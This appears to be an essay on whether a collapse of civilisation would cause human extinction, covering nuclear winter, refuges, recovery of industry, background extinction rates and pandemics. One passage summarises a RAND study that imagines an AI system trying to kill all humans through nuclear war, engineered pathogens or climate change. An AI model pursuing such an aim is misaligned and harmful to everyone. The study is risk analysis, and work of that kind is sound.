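All of these figures assume that the soot rises too high for the weather to wash it out. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the same war of 100 small weapons but found only a small effect on global temperature, which disappeared into normal variation after five years. They simulated the fires instead of estimating the soot from the amount of fuel in a city. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot,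 not far below the usual estimate of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it.

They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, and the cooling closely resembled that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree about how a bombed city burns but largely agree on how soot in the stratosphere affects the climate.

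Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces much of this disagreement to different assumptions about fuel. Mills and colleagues estimated fuel from population density and assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. The Los Alamos group modelled a suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had good data for it and partly because a weapons laboratory did not want to pick a foreign city as a target. The climate scientist Alan Robock and several colleagues objected that this suburb could not have produced a firestorm. By their calculation, the burn area held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, while a firestorm needs about 4. They added that the simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas the firestorms of the Second World War burned for hours.

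The Los Alamos group replied with two more simulations. With 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre the fire made about twice as much soot, and with 72 grams only about six times as much, because it ran short of oxygen. They also argued that they had already overestimated soot, perhaps tenfold or more, by assuming that all the carbon in the fuel became soot. And they expected the concrete buildings of Indian and Pakistani cities to collapse into rubble that would smoulder instead of blazing. Their reply is reasonable on the quantity of soot but less convincing on how high it would rise, since they admitted leaving out the extra lift a plume gains when moisture condenses inside it. The moisture could also rain some of the soot out, so leaving it out might bias the result in either direction.

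Later modelling suggests that both groups may be right about the kinds of fire they assumed. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, simulated the individual fire plumes of the same war and fed the resulting soot into a global climate model. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs burned dense city centres, and by little or nothing if they burned suburbs.

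Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that opinion has split by employer since the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible nuclear strike has shaped their judgement. The pattern is clear, but the Livermore result doesn't fit it very well, and how a concrete apartment block burns can't be inferred from who funded the study.

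The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject, and their committee did not decide between the competing studies. It ran no models of its own and gave no death toll for any war. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems, farming and people would respond. It recommended that several modelling groups run the same scenarios so that others can compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

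The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. It judged that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The estimate of 5 billion deaths is based on a war with 4,400 warheads, so it is near the severe end of what might happen. The severe end is still the right case to examine for extinction, because if people would survive 150 million tonnes of soot, they would also survive 5 million.

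### Who could still eat

A winter of that severity would very probably end global civilisation. By the end of the second year, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Power stations, refineries and drug factories would lose specialists to starvation and the search for food, and most also need parts and materials from abroad. Governments would have to keep functioning while most of their citizens starved.

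Yet by the same calculation, there would still be food for about 1.4 billion people at the end of the second year. That number would fall further, because harvests would get worse before they recovered. But even a tenth of today's crops could feed hundreds of millions of people, provided they lived where crops still grew.

Survival would therefore depend heavily on location. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied humanity's survival after a collapse for the Forethought Foundation, cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the northern hemisphere by 10 to 30 °C and the southern by 5 to 10 °C. The north cools more because most of the targets and land are there, while the southern oceans hold a great deal of heat. Australia does unusually well in the famine estimates because wheat supplies almost half of its calories, and its simulated wheat barely suffered or, in some of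 the wars, grew better. This gives little reason for confidence, since the result rests largely on one crop in one model and refugees would also try to reach Australia.

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson assessed which island nations could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared those nations on published indices of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. In an earlier paper on pandemics, they ranked 20 island states on nine measures of location, population, resources and society, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland took the first three places.

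Boyd and Wilson then examined New Zealand more closely, with less reassuring results. The country grows far more food than it eats, but it imports much of its fuel and makes few of the components for its machinery. Without trade, its farms might lose the use of their tractors and its towns might lose power, even with plenty of food in the country. An island can therefore be an excellent refuge for people without being able to sustain an industrial society. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu are on the list because many of their people already live with little industry.

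Fishing would help in the same places. The sea cools more slowly than the land, and in the largest war modelled, the growth of the plankton that fish depend on fell by 37 per cent, while crop calories fell by about 90 per cent. Fish supply too little of the world's food to save billions, but a village on a cold coast might live on them. Rodriguez mentions Chile and the Pacific islands for this reason in a podcast interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021).

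Stored food would last longer if fewer people survived to eat it. Rodriguez uses the science writer Lewis Dartnell's term "grace period" for the time when survivors can live on what is left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. If half of humanity died, she thinks the supplies would last the rest between several months and a year, although in the interview she puts food and grain at no more than a couple of weeks. These estimates are therefore rough. If 99 per cent died, the food could last for years, as long as people ate the perishable items first. The survivors would need that time, because few office workers know how to grow potatoes, let alone in a cold, dark summer.

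Radioactive fallout would also be uneven. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a war of 10,000 megatons would leave lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the land in the northern hemisphere. American and Russian weapons now total about 2,500 megatons, so simple scaling gives up to 7.5 per cent. Abandoned nuclear reactors might melt down too, but the world has only about 440 civilian ones. Australia has one, and an area the size of the one Chernobyl contaminated would cover about a fiftieth of the country. Fallout would still be a serious problem, because people live close together and 7.5 per cent of the land could hold billions of them, but there would be large areas where it would kill nobody quickly.

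### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez asks how likely a collapse is to kill everyone within about a generation. She considers only global collapses that last more than six months, and excludes later disasters and the possibility that survivors never rebuild industry. Her three cases start with different death tolls.

| Example | Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, in her judgement |
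|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Large nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the pandemic would cause a collapse at all. A commenter on her essay argues more strongly that if half the population died, the survivors would need only half as much food and could abandon the worst farmland and the least productive oil wells. If society collapsed anyway, Rodriguez expects people to fight over supplies until only 10 to 100 million were left. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but in those disasters survivors could expect help to arrive, which nobody could expect after this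 collapse.

The main objection to her optimism is that modern people are helpless without modern systems. She takes it seriously, citing European explorers, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who starved where local people were thriving. She replies that subsistence farmers already know how to feed themselves, and that other survivors would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and books. She checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved the explorers. But looking up a technique is far easier than carrying it out when hungry, and the surviving farmers would face weather they had never farmed in.

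She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine after the large nuclear war. They would need to live on stored food, fishing and whatever still grew for at most a decade, until ordinary farming could resume. In this case 90 per cent of people die at the start, which is already a larger share than the 80 per cent or so who starve in the worst famine estimates.

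If only 800,000 people survived, they might live in groups too small to last. Rodriguez puts the *minimum viable population*, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to persist, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. This is near the bottom of the range Torres gives. A smaller population would have a higher risk of inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez gives the example of about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews who descend from some 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago.

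Small groups could also find one another. If the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rivers, roads and the ruins of cities would draw people together, and some survivors would have radios or working cars. She worries more that groups would avoid each other for fear of infection, though she doubts that thousands of them would all keep apart for a whole generation.

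Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which would mean the death of between 99.999 and 99.9999 per cent of humanity. With so few people left, bad harvests, storms and disease might wipe out the remaining groups one after another. These thresholds are rough estimates. She spent about an hour on several of the questions behind them, relied heavily on interviews and popular books, and presents the work as a first step.

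### What makes the survivors' risks add up

Her reasoning depends heavily on there being many groups in different places. Suppose a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and left 8 million, living in 800 groups of 10,000. Suppose also that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. This is very pessimistic, given how long the smaller population of Tasmania survived alone, though the Tasmanians already knew how to live there. If the fates of the groups are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

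0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

The number of groups matters as much as the number of people. With 800,000 survivors there would be only 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction would rise to 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent. Rodriguez thinks 99 per cent is too high for a group of that size. At 90 per cent, the most she would accept, the chance of human extinction falls to roughly 1 in 5,000.

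Independence is the weak point, as she says herself. The cold would affect every group, if not equally. All the survivors might crowd into the one region where crops still grew, and a single drought or a war between them could then kill everybody. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a chance *c* that a common cause wipes out every group, whatever each group does. If it strikes, extinction is certain. If it does not, which has probability 1 − *c*, the groups face their separate risks as before:

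P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × 0.99^800

| Chance of a common cause, *c* | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.03% |

Once *c* is above about 1 in 3,000, it adds more to the risk of extinction than all the separate risks together. At 5 per cent, it accounts for nearly all of that risk. Better seeds and tools might raise each group's chance of survival tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent, but the risk of extinction would fall only from 5.03 to 5.00 per cent. Coupling therefore depends mostly on common causes, as long as there are many groups and each has a real chance of surviving.

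A common cause could make extinction more likely by making life harder everywhere, without killing everyone at once. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the world after the war is harsher than anyone expected, so that every group has a 99.9 per cent chance of dying out instead of 99 per cent. The average risk to a group hardly changes, rising from 99 to 99.09 per cent. But in the harsher world, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 0.999^800, or about 45 per cent. One-tenth of that is 4.5 per cent, which makes extinction about 140 times as likely as before. Nuclear winter could plausibly work like this, because if the models are wrong about the cold, they may be wrong in the same direction for New Zealand, Chile and Vanuatu.

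Rodriguez treats the groups as independent and therefore gets a lower estimate than the evidence supports, though this doesn't show that the true figure is high. For nuclear winter to wipe out every group, the cold would have to leave every refuge without enough food from farming, fishing and stores for years, and current models show nothing close to that in the south.

### Could anything reach everyone?

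In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI system could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. For each method, they reviewed published research, consulted specialists at RAND and tried to describe a scenario that would conclusively threaten extinction. They assumed an attacker who wanted everyone dead, which tests human survival more severely than a war that states fight for ordinary reasons.

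Nuclear war seemed the least able to cause human extinction. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to kill them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even an attack meant to burn as much as possible would probably put less material into the atmosphere than the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The researchers thought that such a war would be a catastrophe but that some people would survive it.

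The researchers could not rule out extinction from a pathogen or extreme warming, but they could not show that either would definitely cause it. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000, the number in the last of Rodriguez's cases, so an attacker would also need some way to reach isolated communities. Extreme warming could in principle make all of Earth uninhabitable. Causing extinction in either way would take a large effort over a long time, and people would have a chance to notice and respond.

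The RAND study gives no probabilities, so "could not rule out" may mean one chance in ten or one in a million. It also considers the three dangers mainly one at a time, although a war might easily bring both famine and disease. Failing to find a conclusive route to extinction is weaker evidence than showing that none exists, particularly when the search relies on what specialists can imagine.

Nuclear winter could end civilisation without ending the species, partly because it is worst around the cities and northern grain belts and fades within about a decade. Warming that made every region uninhabitable would leave no refuge. A pathogen falls between the two, because islands and remote villages are safe only until something carries it there.

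## Survivors who never rebuild industry

People on a remote island might escape famine and disease but still lose the industrial world that supplied their fuel, metal and medicine. If their descendants never rebuild advanced industry, the result is an unrecovered collapse. Its likelihood depends on how much the survivors lose and what stops them from rebuilding.

### From foraging to factories

In the worst case, people lose farming as well as industry. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) divides recovery from that point into three stages and uses history to estimate how long each would take.

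| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming | 2,000 years, perhaps only 500 | Early farming in the Near East, and how fast ancient populations recovered from declines |
| Farming villages to a state like medieval England | 2,500 years | 23 historical records of growing social complexity |
| Pre-industrial state to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in agriculture since about 1500 |

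The stages add up to about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These are typical times for societies that completed each stage in good conditions, so they show how long recovery might take if it happens, but not how likely it is. The evidence for the first stage is also weak, since a population that grows back after a famine has not had to invent farming. Jehn expects survivors to regain a pre-industrial society within a few thousand years if the collapse has not ruined the environment, but is much less sure that they would get further.

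Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people will discover it again wherever the climate allows. Industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez considers what this implies for long-term recovery in a draft from 2019 and 2020. She later published it with a warning that parts are probably wrong and that she had become less optimistic.

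A single industrial revolution doesn't prove that industrial revolutions are rare. By the eighteenth century, ideas and goods travelled so widely that Britain's methods would reach other countries before they could industrialise on their own. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its iron output rose sharply before growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some economic historians think that Song China or the Roman Empire could have industrialised with better luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture that rewarded invention.

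Rodriguez models industrialisation as a random event that is equally likely in every year after farming begins. If the average wait is τ years, the chance that a society still has no industry after t years is

P(no industry by year t) = e^(−t/τ)

Her best guess for τ is 10,000 years, which gives a 90 per cent range of about 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic version assumes that Britain was lucky and that only one in ten re-runs of history would have produced industry so soon. The average wait then rises to about 90,000 years, and the range to 4,400 to 280,000. We cannot tell from one event which version is closer to the truth. Survivors would also have different advantages and handicaps from the first farmers. The most discussed handicap is a shortage of fuel.

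### Coal, oil and heat

The first steam engines wasted most of their fuel and were worth running mainly where coal was cheap. Engineers learned from these engines how to build better ones. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, asks whether a society without easily mined coal would ever get the chance to experiment in this way. His essay was written for *Aeon*, and a blog reposted it as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016).

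Dartnell thinks heat would be the main difficulty. A water wheel can turn a machine, but smelting iron, firing bricks and making glass or cement all need high temperatures for hours or days. Coal provided that heat for most of industrial history, and miners have already taken the coal that was easiest to reach. Some seams still lie near the surface, for example in Germany, but mining them often requires heavy machinery and constant pumping.

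Charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air, is the best-tested substitute. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) cites Dartnell's example of Brazil, where ironworks smelt ore with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. Charcoal can therefore support a large iron industry, although Brazil's plantations use tractors, lorries and fertiliser.

By a rough estimate, charcoal could support ironmaking in a small industrial country. If a hectare of managed forest grows four tonnes of dry wood a year, and that wood yields enough charcoal to make a tonne of iron, then a million tonnes of iron a year would take a million hectares, about half the area of Wales. Matching today's steel output of nearly two billion tonnes would take almost half of the world's present forest for charcoal alone.

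Hydropower would help, since a dam can drive machinery and generate electricity without burning anything. Dartnell therefore suggests that industry would have the best chance where there are both fast rivers and large forests, such as in Scandinavia or Canada. Solar panels are less promising, because making new ones takes much of the advanced industry that survivors would be trying to rebuild. According to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he concludes that starting again without fossil fuels might be possible but would be extremely difficult.

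The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful, arguing in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died. But he considers the loss of accessible coal a serious obstacle to recovery and another reason to stop burning it now. One of Jehn's readers argues that industrial society was possible only because fossil fuel supplies were growing, so nobody will rebuild it once they decline. Brazil's ironworks are evidence against such a strong claim. The shortage of coal seems more likely to make a second industrial revolution smaller, slower and confined to fewer places than to prevent it.

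### Metals, books and machines

Miners have used up the richest and shallowest metal ores too, but most of that metal is still in buildings, vehicles and landfill. Jehn points out that it might be easier to get than before, because people have already refined it and survivors would only have to melt it. For iron, this would also save most of the fuel, since turning ore into metal takes far more energy than melting scrap.

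This advantage would not last forever. Rodriguez expects surviving infrastructure to be only starting to decay after a hundred years, but steel rusts. People who rebuilt within a few centuries would still have plenty of steel, but much less would remain after 5,000 years. Copper and gold last longer. Some metals in electronics are spread so thinly through each device that a village smith could not recover them.

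Knowledge would fade in a similar way. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died, because any skills they haven't taught die with them. Small groups with no written records may be especially vulnerable, as the possible loss of skills in Tasmania suggests. Survivors of a modern collapse would have millions of books, as well as engines and generators to take apart. They would also know that such machines are possible, which is an important advantage. Europeans had the skill to build wheelbarrows long before they adopted them, but they lacked the idea.

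A speaker quoted by the Long Now Foundation doubts that survivors could learn much from relics. He argues that people could still see the engineering of Egypt, Rome and the Maya after those societies fell, but that an aqueduct is useless without a society to maintain it. A chemistry textbook is of little use to someone without glassware, acids or spare time. Books would help most if some communities stayed literate and well fed throughout the collapse. Otherwise, the survivors' descendants would have to learn to read again before they could use the books, and most of the paper might have rotted by then.

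### Soils, climate and numbers

Industry needs workers who do not have to grow food. Crops take nitrogen, potassium and phosphorus out of the soil, and farmers now replace them largely with fertiliser from factories and mines. Without it, harvests shrink and more people have to farm.

According to Rodriguez's summary of Dartnell's book, survivors could supply all three nutrients by older methods, using manure for nitrogen, wood ash for potassium and crushed bones for phosphorus. Adding sulphuric acid to the bones makes the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb, and survivors with some skill in chemistry could make the acid from common minerals. With these fertilisers, crop rotation and good tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, roughly as in Britain after its agricultural revolution.

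Phosphorus is the hardest of the three to replace, because so much of it washes away. Rodriguez thinks enough remains in the ground to last several centuries. Sceptics reply that mining companies have taken the easiest deposits and that much of what farmers used is now in lakes and oceans. Both may be right, but a population a hundredth the size of today's would need far less and could avoid farming badly eroded land. Worn-out soil would probably delay recovery but not prevent it.

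A hostile climate would be much harder to work around. Farming may have begun when it did because the climate had become warm and stable, and if that stability ended, survivors might find farming harder than the first farmers did. Rodriguez says she has become less optimistic mainly because of extreme warming. She notes that temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so people might have to wait far longer than written history for good conditions.

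Such warming would have to spoil every farming region, though, and some cold places might become easier to farm. The danger is greatest if the climate also swings unpredictably, so that a crop suited to one decade fails in the next. A society that burns most of its remaining coal before it collapses leaves its survivors with both a hotter world and less fuel, so the two obstacles are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

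A small population has fewer specialists, fewer inventors and less demand for factory goods. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world population in 2500 BC. A population can recover within centuries. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the population regained its former size in about two centuries. If half died, the recovery required growth of about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, 80 million people would take about 660 years to reach 800 million, roughly the world population when Britain began to industrialise. But medieval Europeans still had their farms, animals and towns, which survivors of a larger catastrophe might lack.

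### Estimates of the chance of recovery

Rodriguez expects leftover materials and knowledge to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than development was the first time. This reduces her best guess for the recovery time to between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess to between 1,000 and 33,000 years. She puts the chance that humanity recovers at between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

Rodriguez's range accounts only for the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone before they have rebuilt. She assumes that survivors will rebuild if they have enough time, so scarce fuel and poor soil affect her figures only by lengthening the time needed to rebuild. An additional 10 per cent chance of some permanent obstacle would lower the range to between 87 and 90 per cent. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of such an obstacle, and it could easily matter more than everything in her calculation.

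Other researchers mostly give judgements without numbers. In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield thinks that permanent collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) reports that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover fully in most cases, while an earlier analysis by Baum and several colleagues was less optimistic. A forum post that proposes a more careful model, *modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, notes that these opinions already influence how funders divide large sums between preventing collapse and preventing extinction.

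Baum compares the two endings by dividing the future value that a collapse would be expected to destroy by the value that extinction would destroy. If a recovered civilisation would be as good as one that had never collapsed, and a permanently collapsed one would be worth almost nothing by comparison, this ratio is the chance of never recovering. A 3 per cent chance would then make a collapse 3 per cent as bad as extinction in the long run. Belfield doubts that a recovered civilisation would be as good. He thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

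### Losing the intelligence that builds

All of these estimates assume that the survivors' descendants would still be able to build machines if they had the means. But in Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), many species have travelled between the stars and then lost the kind of intelligence that made travel possible. The astronomer Milan Ćirković borrowed the novel's title for a 2005 essay that treats this loss as a serious answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are on average nearly two billion years older than Earth, so some civilisations have had plenty of time to spread.

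The idea rests on adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits in living things. A trait spreads when it helps its owners leave more offspring, and may disappear when its burdens outweigh its benefits. Toolmaking intelligence is burdensome because large brains use a lot of energy and children take years to learn what they need. In the novel, conscious thought evolved to deal with unfamiliar problems. A species that fully masters its technology might come to run it by instinct, as we throw a stone without calculating its path. Its later descendants might become so well adapted to their surroundings that they need no tools.

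One of Schroeder's characters argues that people could move into a crocodile swamp and live there using machines, but that over thousands or millions of years a war or system failure would interrupt the technology. The crocodiles would then take over again, because they only need to swim and eat. Ćirković describes a cycle in which a species depends first on its body, then on technology, and then, after its scattered settlements lose contact, on its body again. If humans went through this cycle, their civilisation would end without any apparent disaster. Their descendants would survive, but Homo sapiens might disappear by evolving into another species, which is called pseudoextinction.

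The argument assumes that the benefits of intelligence would stop outweighing its drawbacks, and that this would last long enough for evolution to remove it. It also assumes that nobody would try to stop the change, an assumption Ćirković finds weak. A civilisation that saw the danger could build many layers of protection and keep adding to them, and even if each layer eventually failed, he sees no clear reason why the whole system must. He also notes that adaptationism explains mass extinctions poorly, because luck often matters more than fitness when an asteroid hits. The reasoning can also become circular if the only evidence that a species was poorly adapted is that it died out.

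A further objection to Schroeder's argument is that survivors of a collapse would still need intelligence. Foragers and farmers without machines depend on tools, planning, language and teaching every day, and humans lived by foraging for most of 200,000 years without losing any of these abilities. The argument fits a comfortable species with automatic technology much better than it fits people struggling to feed themselves with stone tools. Evolution might still favour different skills in the two cases, and nothing in a forager's life selects for skill in metallurgy or calculus. But early foragers had never needed those skills either, and their descendants learned both. Over 5,000 or even 30,000 years, a shortage of coal is more likely than a loss of intelligence to keep survivors from rebuilding industry.

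### How delay could end the species

Humanity can survive for a very long time without advanced technology, but it cannot deflect an asteroid or leave Earth. If the survivors never rebuild, some natural disaster will eventually kill them all. Even if none does, the Sun will make Earth too hot to live on in about a billion years. P(species ends | civilisation ends) therefore rises with the length of time considered, even when every survivor of the original collapse is safe and well fed.

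Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how fast it could rise. They assume that natural disasters of all kinds together carry a constant yearly risk μ of ending humanity. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt), and the chance of dying out within that time is

P(extinction within t years) = 1 − e^(−μt)

They then ask which values of μ fit the fact that we are still here. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, the chance of lasting the 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has certainly existed would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. For their more relaxed limit, they reject any μ that would have given our survival less than about a one in ten chance. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 gives

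μ = ln 10 / t ≈ 2.3 / t

With t = 200,000 years, the limit is about 1 in 87,000 a year. With t = 2 million years, the age of the genus *Homo*, it is about 1 in 870,000. The second limit is tighter because the record is longer. But several human species died out during those 2 million years while the genus survived, so anyone concerned with *Homo sapiens* alone has a reason to use the looser limit.

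| Years without recovery | Extinct at 1 in 87,000 a year | Extinct at 1 in 870,000 | Extinct at 1 in 8.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | more than 99.9% | 68% | 11% |

The last column is only an illustration, included because the other two use upper limits. The true risk could be at least ten times lower, because a record of survival can rule out high risks but cannot distinguish a low risk from a very low one.

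This record has the same bias as the record of past collapses, because only survivors can study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, the populations that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, so their histories would be much shorter than ours. Their simplest model of this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. This reasoning fails if science could not have appeared much sooner than it did. They find this implausible because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

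Fossils provide a rough check. After a correction for gaps in the record, the typical species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 970,000 years, which implies a risk close to the tighter limit. Estimates of the risk for mammals in general range from about one and a half times that limit to a small fraction of it. Homo sapiens may be safer than most mammals because people live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, so the chance of at least one such impact in a million years is about 15 per cent, though not every impact of that size would kill everyone.

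Baum objects to using this record to dismiss natural risks today. He argues that the calculation assumes a constant risk, but the population has changed completely even if the hazards have not. A solar storm barely affected foragers but could disable the power grids that a modern city depends on. There was also no civilisation for most of human history, so that period can't show how easily one might collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this and apply their limit only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen.

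His objection is weaker for people who have already lost their civilisation. Foragers and simple farmers have no power grid to lose, and a disease would spread more slowly without aeroplanes. Their lives would resemble those of the people whose survival the limit is based on. But survivors might be fewer and less widely spread, and they might inherit a hotter climate or an engineered pathogen that their ancestors never faced. Any of these could push the true risk above the limit.

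Whether extinction or recovery comes first is a race between two rates. If recovery has a constant chance each year and takes τ years on average, the chance that a natural disaster wins is

P(extinction before recovery) = μ / (μ + 1/τ)

At the tighter limit on μ, the chance that survivors die out before rebuilding industry is 1.1 per cent if recovery takes 10,000 years on average and 9 per cent if it takes 90,000. At the looser limit, the chances are 10 per cent and 51 per cent. If recovery is impossible, the chance is 100 per cent for any μ above zero. If something permanently prevented survivors from rebuilding industry, the species would therefore eventually die out too, but this could take hundreds of thousands of years.

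Recovery would bring its own dangers, because a society able to track asteroids could probably also build nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, about 290 times the tighter limit on natural risk, which is 1 in 870,000 a year. An industrial civilisation that ran a 1 in 3,000 risk every year would last 3,000 years on average, while foragers whose risk was at the natural limit would last 870,000.

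## A human-only pandemic and mirror bacteria

If an engineered disease ended civilisation, the chance that humanity would also die out would depend largely on what the disease could infect. A disease that infected only humans would leave crops, livestock, libraries and power stations intact for anyone who survived. *Mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, might also kill the animals and plants that survivors would need.

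### Why disease seldom kills everyone

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that the 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people and that smallpox killed perhaps 500 million in the twentieth century. The plague of Justinian killed about 25 million people in the sixth century, over a tenth of the world's population. After European diseases reached Native American peoples who had no immunity to them, the Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95 per cent and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent.

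A loss of 98 per cent worldwide would still leave about 160 million people. For a disease to end the species directly, almost everyone must catch it and almost everyone who catches it must die. If *a* is the share of people infected and *f* is the share of those people who die, then

share surviving = 1 − a × f

| Share infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
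| 95% | 100% | 400 million |
| 100% | 98% | 160 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere in a range that goes up to 80,000 survivors. For only 80,000 people to survive, both shares would have to be at least 99.999 per cent.

Isolation limits the share of people who are infected. Some communities live on islands or in forests that outsiders rarely visit, and others can close their borders once they know of the danger. Transmission also falls during an epidemic, because each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. In the standard textbook model, a disease that each early case passes to three others dies out with about 6 per cent of the population still uninfected, which today would be nearly 500 million people. The share of infected people who die is unlikely to reach 100 per cent, because a few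 people may have genetic resistance. A germ that kills its host quickly also has less time to spread, so natural selection may favour milder strains.

None of this makes extinction impossible. Untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, and the 1918 flu reached almost every human community. No known disease is both that deadly and that widespread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think evolution is unlikely to produce one, but they worry that biotechnology could. They also note that disease has wiped out several amphibian species and one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. But the whole rat species lived on one island, so its extinction is weak evidence about human prospects.

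### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Nobody has data on pandemics that kill a whole intelligent species, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk with three rough methods. One used an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would.

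They based their next estimate on a detailed assessment of American research on dangerous viruses. After allowing for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries, they put the chance that such work causes a pandemic at 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.

They also extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law. This means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is about x^(−0.5), so an attack that kills 100 people is a tenth as likely as an attack that kills one. For 5 billion deaths the formula gives

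5,000,000,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction. They used the same method, with different figures, to estimate the risk from biological warfare.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | about 1 in 4,600 |
| 2008 survey, natural pandemic | about 1 in 180,000 |
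| Research on dangerous viruses | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
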